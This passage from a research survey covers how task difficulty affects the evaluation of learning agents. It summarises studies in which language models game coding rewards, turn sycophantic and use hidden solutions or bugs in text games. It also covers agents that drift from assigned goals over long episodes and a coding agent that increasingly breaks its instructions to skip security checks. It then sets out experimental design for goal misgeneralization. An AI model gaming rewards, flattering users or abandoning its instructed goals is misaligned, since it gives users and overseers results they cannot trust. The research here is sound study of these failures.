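Reward hacking can also spread between tasks when neither is a harder version of the other. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game coding rewards raised its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of gaming coding rewards from 4.2% to 28.3%.

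### When the task itself gets harder

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) varied difficulty directly. They gave language models text games and a set of files, some of which contained the solution or revealed a bug in the game. The software automatically recorded when a model used the solution or the bug. Three games had five difficulty levels each. *Wordle* became harder with fewer guesses, the *15-Puzzle* with more initial shuffles, and the *Tower of Hanoi* with more disks. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves in the shortest solution.

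Across most of the five models and three games, hacking became steadily more common as the game became harder. Roth and colleagues ran only ten games for each combination of model, game and difficulty, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. The overall trend is more reliable than any single rate.

In a separate test, they made the hack harder, for example by burying the solution deeper among other files, and models hacked less. A harder environment can therefore raise or lower the rate of reward hacking, depending on whether the honest solution or the hack became harder. This could help explain why Khalifa and colleagues' models hacked less on the harder programming problems. It also means a single number for an environment's difficulty isn't enough to predict how often agents will hack.

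Longer episodes also revealed many hacks that a one-game test would have missed. Three models played ten games of *Wordle* in a row and could remember the earlier ones. They often needed several games to discover the hidden solution, but once a model had used it, it almost always used it again.

The rates also varied greatly between types of hack. GLM-5.1 looked up a hidden solution in 10% of its runs, but read its opponent's secret instructions in 60%. Some cases may be innocent, since the standard instructions didn't forbid opening other files. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced but did not eliminate them.

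These experiments tested models that had already finished training, so they show how difficulty affects the use of a loophole, but not whether training in a harder game would make models more likely to look for one. Training does seem to affect how often models hack. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had gone through reinforcement learning, hacked substantially more often than the closely related DeepSeek-V3 on identical tasks.

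### Goal drift over long episodes

An agent may also start with the right goal and gradually abandon it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025, *Technical Report*) studied this problem, which they call goal drift, in a simulated investment fund. They instructed the agent to pursue a goal, such as reducing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In one test, the agent first had to pursue profit for up to 64 steps as a means to that goal, then return to the original goal for ten steps.

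The researchers measured drift by comparing the agent with a baseline run that had no competing goal:

drift = max(0, φ_baseline − φ_test)

Here φ is the share of available money the agent put into stocks that fit its goal. If φ is 80% in the baseline run and 60% in the test, drift is 0.2. A second score measured whether the agent failed to sell the stocks it had bought during the profit phase.

All four models drifted more after longer profit phases, but the amount varied widely. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes), though it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones. Failing to sell was generally more common than buying the wrong stocks, so a test that measured only purchases would have underestimated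 drift.

To find out why length mattered, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a meaningless message of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random sentences, drift scores rose with the number of replies. They suspect that agents copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, and that a longer history gives them more to copy. Most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

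Later models resist drift much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulation and pressed agents to give up a profit goal. Every model tested except GPT-4o mini showed practically no drift over 30 steps. But when models took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, many continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the right goal.

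The length of the inherited history also mattered. In a version with a temporary goal, two models reliably recovered within ten steps after a 16-step temporary phase, but only GPT-5.1 did after a 32-step one. Most of the others recognized the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old stocks. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, although the agent may still have the right goal and fail to carry it out.

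There is no standard way to tell goal drift from a sensible change of plan. According to the review *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), the distinction remains difficult to make, and proposed measures of goal drift are still at an early stage.

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of this ambiguity by giving agents instructions that they either followed or broke. The agents completed 12 programming tasks in a row. In one setting, their instructions put speed ahead of repeated security checks, while the code contained comments in favor of the checks. GPT-5 mini broke the instruction more and more often, and by the ninth task it did so in all ten runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 never broke it, and Grok Code Fast 1 broke it in one run.

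The tasks came in a random order, so the increase can't be due to later tasks being harder. By the later tasks, the agent had a longer history and had also read more comments in favour of security, and the experiment doesn't separate these two causes.

GPT-5 mini's errors also became more consistent as the episode went on, unlike those that Hägele and colleagues measured. If we count each broken instruction as an error, error-incoherence is 0 at the ninth task, because all ten runs failed in the same way. This is probably because the comments kept pushing every run in the same direction, whereas nothing in a GPQA question pushes a model towards one particular wrong answer.

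## How should an experiment report difficulty so that its claim can be checked?

Experiments on difficulty often change several things at once, as the comparison of reward hacking on HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset did. Readers can check a claim about a harder setting only if the researchers measured the easier and harder settings in the same way, say which property they changed, and give evidence that the agents were competent in both.

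### What each measure costs

Most of the theoretical measures require a table of every state, and the computation grows quickly with the size of the table. For S states and A actions, Conserva and Rauber give the time to compute the diameter as S^3.5 × A, ignoring logarithmic factors. The time for the value norm and the gaps is S² × A, multiplied by a factor that depends on the weight given to later rewards. Adding ten irrelevant lights to the corridor multiplies its number of states by 1,024. Computing the value norm would then take about a million times as long, and computing the diameter about 34 billion times as long.

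Building the table for a real game is a large project. One state of the Atari simulator takes up 10 to 12 kilobytes, so 100 million states, the most that Laidlaw and colleagues allowed, would fill over a terabyte. They compressed the states and still used up to 500 gigabytes of memory. In *Pong*, their program explored more than 20,000 state-action pairs per second on 64 processor cores. At 20,000 per second, an environment with 100 million states and six actions would take more than eight hours to explore.

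Training PPO or DQN for the full five million steps generally took two to eight hours. The slowest tables took days to build, so for those environments, training an agent to see what happened would have been quicker. A table is more useful when researchers want to know why an agent failed, or when many researchers will reuse it.

| What researchers need | Measures | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| A table of all states | State count, diameter, value norm, gaps, effective horizon | Under a minute to about five days per environment in BRIDGE |
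| A simulator | GORP's sample complexity, scores of random networks | 56 million episodes per task for POIC |
| One agent's experience | Lambda discrepancy | Two value estimates for the same agent |
| Several trained agents | Memory improvability, item response theory | At least two sets of training runs for the first, results from dozens of agents for the second |
| Annotations | Alpha, demand ratings | A named proxy goal and a check of each level, or a language model's ratings of each task |

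Tables for small gridworlds take little compute to produce, so researchers using these environments have little reason to omit the measures in the first row. For full-length CoinRun, they could instead report how many steps a standard agent needs and alpha for each proxy goal they have thought of.

### Environments that vary one property at a time

Some researchers build environments whose difficulty they can adjust directly. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) presents bsuite, a collection of small experiments. Each experiment fixes the environments, the number of episodes and the analysis, and is meant to test one ability. Running the whole suite with DQN cost less than $6 at 2019 prices.

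Osband and colleagues tested memory with a simplified T-maze, in which the agent sees a signal at the first step and has to act on it N steps later, with N between 1 and 100. DQN has no memory and learned nothing when N was above 1. A2C, which used a recurrent network here, did well up to N = 30 but about as badly as random play beyond that, because the network had been trained on sequences of 30 steps. Testing only N = 10 and N = 20 would have suggested that longer delays make no difference to A2C.

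Another bsuite experiment uses DeepSea, the grid where one wrong move puts the large reward out of reach, in sizes from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50. Only a version of DQN designed for exploration performed well on the larger grids. Changing the grid size alters several measures by different amounts. From 10 × 10 to 20 × 20, the number of cells rises by a factor of 4, while the chance that random play finds the reward falls by a factor of 1,024. Researchers should therefore report both the size of each grid and its measured difficulty.

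*MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) argues that bsuite's environments still mix several kinds of difficulty. Its basic environment has eight states, and the agent can move from any state to any other. One state gives a reward, so the agent only has to learn which action leads there. Researchers can then add only one complication, such as delayed rewards, random transitions, irrelevant features or pictures in place of state numbers.

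These experiments run quickly enough to repeat many times. A later version of *MDP Playground* describes a test of five reward delays with 100 random seeds each. The 500 runs took about 300 minutes on one laptop core, whereas a single DQN run on Atari had taken the researchers four days of processor time.

Rajan and colleagues left out generalization because they could not control it independently of the other properties. Researchers can control alpha, the share of distinguishing levels, independently because changing it leaves each level unchanged. Neither bsuite nor MDP Playground varies alpha, so a good score on either is no evidence that an agent will pursue the intended goal.

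### Do artificial environments represent real ones?

Laidlaw and colleagues object that both suites consist of artificial environments built to have understandable properties, and that neither suite explains mathematically why one setting is harder than another. But the shortened games in BRIDGE are not fully realistic either.

MDP Playground partly answers the objection. Its software can add some of the same complications to Atari games and simulated robots, so researchers can check whether a trend from the small environment also appears there. Delayed rewards and random transitions also lowered average scores in the Atari games, but the trends for delay were noisier. Random transitions helped one agent in *Space Invaders*, possibly because they made it explore more.

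The same amount of a complication can also have very different effects in different environments. "Reward noise of 1", for example, doesn't describe the same difficulty in Atari as in the small environment. Agents learned nothing in Atari when the researchers added as much reward noise as they had in the small environment. They think this is because rewards are much rarer in Atari.

Rajan and colleagues accept that only high-level findings, not the best training settings, carry over from their small environments. Their evidence supports using such environments to identify which property causes a problem. To claim that the problem also occurs in a realistic environment, researchers have to add the same property there and check whether the problem appears.

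### Baselines, settings and seeds

A raw score is hard to interpret without a baseline and an upper reference. The baseline can be random play, and the upper reference can be an optimal policy or a well-tuned agent. We can then rescale the score:

rescaled score = (agent − baseline) / (reference − baseline)

For claims about goals, the baseline should include a program that only pursues the proxy. In Armstrong and colleagues' CoinRun test, for example, the agent collected 59.13% of the coins and the program that only went right collected 55.50%. If every coin was reachable, the agent's rescaled score is about 8%, because it gained 3.63 of the 44.50 percentage points available above that program's score.

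The agent's hyperparameters, such as its learning rate and the size of its network, can also produce what looks like an effect of difficulty. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) warn that popular algorithms are sensitive to these settings and to details of the code. Rajan and colleagues found that one DQN agent scored higher as rewards became more common, while other agents did not. They traced the difference to its exploration rate, which stayed fixed while the others' declined. In another of their tests, the Rainbow algorithm did badly with images because of a bug in its code.

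Keeping the hyperparameters fixed makes it easier to attribute a change in results to the environment. But settings that suit an easy environment may work poorly in a hard one. Conserva and Rauber tuned each agent's hyperparameters separately for each environment when they measured hardness, but used one set per agent for their benchmark. A reasonable compromise is to use the same settings in every environment, then retune them in the hardest one to see whether the conclusion changes.

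Researchers also need several seeds, because chance affects both training and the choice of levels. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) describes ten runs of the same algorithm, split into two groups of five. The average learning curves of the two groups looked as if they came from different algorithms.

The number of seeds an experiment needs depends on its claim. *Position* (2024), on the limits of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, finds that researchers may need hundreds or thousands of seeds per algorithm and environment to identify the best algorithm reliably. Ten seeds can reveal a large effect but can't rule out a rare failure. If none of ten agents learns the wrong goal, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). With 100 agents and no failures, that upper limit falls to about 3%.

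Finally, researchers should test the agent's competence separately. They can first try the agent on new levels where the intended goal and the proxy goal call for the same behaviour. On levels where the goals call for different behaviour, they should count how often it achieves the intended goal, the proxy goal or neither.

### A worked example with 360 training runs

The following design is an illustration, and nobody has run it. It extends Cheese in the Corner, where the mouse may learn to seek the corner instead of the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found, on one size of board, that making roughly 10% of the training levels distinguishing stops most competent agents from seeking the corner. The experiment would test whether this also holds for harder versions.

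| Property | Settings |
|---|---|
| Board size | 9 × 9, 13 × 13, 17 × 17 |
| Share of moves replaced by random ones | 0%, 10%, 20% |
| Alpha | 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% |
| Seeds per combination | 10 |

This makes 3 × 3 × 4 × 10 = 360 training runs, or 72 billion steps at 200 million steps per run. A larger board increases the distance to the cheese, but it also enlarges the agent's input. Random moves make the mouse harder to control without changing the input. If board size and random moves have the same effect on the learned goal, input size is less likely to explain it. Hiding part of the board would be a poor way to vary difficulty here, because going to the corner can be the best policy for a mouse that can't see the cheese.

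Every run uses the same algorithm and hyperparameters. The researchers save a copy of each agent after 200 million steps, then continue training until its return on levels with the cheese in the corner is within 2% of the best possible. The saved copies can be compared after equal training, and the final agents at roughly equal skill. The 2% threshold applies only to the corner levels because, at an alpha of 10%, a mouse that always missed the cheese on distinguishing levels would lose about 10% of the reward across all training levels. A 2% threshold on all of them would therefore exclude the failure under study.

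For each combination of settings, the researchers would record:

- **Difficulty.** They calculate the number of states and the stochastic effective horizon for a sample of levels, and record how many steps training took. If a supposedly harder setting takes no longer to learn, it is a poor test of carrying over to greater learning difficulty.
- **Competence.** Each agent plays 1,000 new levels with the cheese in the corner. It counts as competent if it succeeds at least 90% as often as an optimal policy.
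- **Goal.** Each agent plays 1,000 new, solvable levels with the cheese elsewhere. The researchers record whether it reaches the cheese first, the corner first or neither, and leave out levels where one lies on the way to the other. A competent agent counts as corner-seeking if it reaches the corner first in more than half of these levels.
- **Ability to pursue the cheese.** They briefly train a copy of each corner-seeking agent on distinguishing levels to check, as Shah and colleagues require, that it learns to reach the cheese much faster than a new agent would.

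Random play, a program that heads for the corner and an optimal policy all play the same test levels for comparison.

Suppose on the easiest board, 9 of 10 agents seek the corner when alpha is 0.1% and none do when alpha is 10%. The table shows four possible results for the largest board with 20% random moves.

| Competent agents at alpha 0.1% / 10% | Corner-seekers at alpha 0.1% | Corner-seekers at alpha 10% | Conclusion |
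|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 10 | 9 | 0 | Supports carry-over |
| 10 / 10 | 9 | 9 | Refutes carry-over |
| 10 / 10 | 0 | 0 | No failure to prevent, so no test of the remedy |
| 4 / 3 | 4 | 1 | Too few competent agents to decide |

In the second result, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of corner-seeking lies above 55%, so the remedy fails for most competent agents. Smaller differences would be inconclusive. If 7 of 10 agents sought the corner at one alpha and 3 of 10 at another, a difference at least that large would occur about 18% of the time even if alpha had no effect.

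The researchers would also be testing eight harder combinations, and any of them could produce a striking result by chance. To account for this, the later version of MDP Playground divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With eight comparisons, the difference between 9 and 1 corner-seekers would still be significant, but the difference between 8 and 2 would not.

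The intermediate values of alpha could show that the result generalizes only in part. If 1% distinguishing levels is enough on the smallest board but the largest needs 10%, these levels help on both boards, but the required share differs between them.

### Is one demonstration enough?

One could object that most of this effort is unnecessary, because a single competent agent that pursues the wrong goal proves that such a failure is possible, however easy the environment was. On this view, difficulty matters only for claims about how common the failure is.

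An experiment that claims only that something can happen does not need a measure of difficulty to support that claim. One CoinRun agent that runs past the coin refutes the idea that a competent agent must have learned the intended goal, and measuring the effective horizon of its levels would not strengthen the refutation. The researchers would still have to show that the agent was competent.

A failure in a maze proves that failure is possible in that maze, but people usually want to know whether it is possible in some other, harder setting. Osband and colleagues made a similar point about success in 2019. They called a program that had mastered Go through self-play an "existence proof", and added that it was unclear whether such an algorithm would do well at driving a car or managing a power plant. To extend a conclusion about failure to a harder environment, we need either a demonstration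 there or a reason to expect the same cause to operate there.

One successful run is weak evidence that a training method prevents goal misgeneralization. Such a claim is about how often the method works, so testing it requires many seeds and a range of difficulties. A single competent agent that pursues the wrong goal is enough to refute a claim that the method always works.

The number of seeds matters even when the question is only whether a failure can happen, because a rare failure is easy to miss. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiment, for example, the capable agent that preferred a white gem was one of 512 agents. If the true rate of such agents is 1 in 512, an experiment with ten seeds has only about a 2% chance of producing one, and an experiment with 360 seeds would still miss it about half the time.
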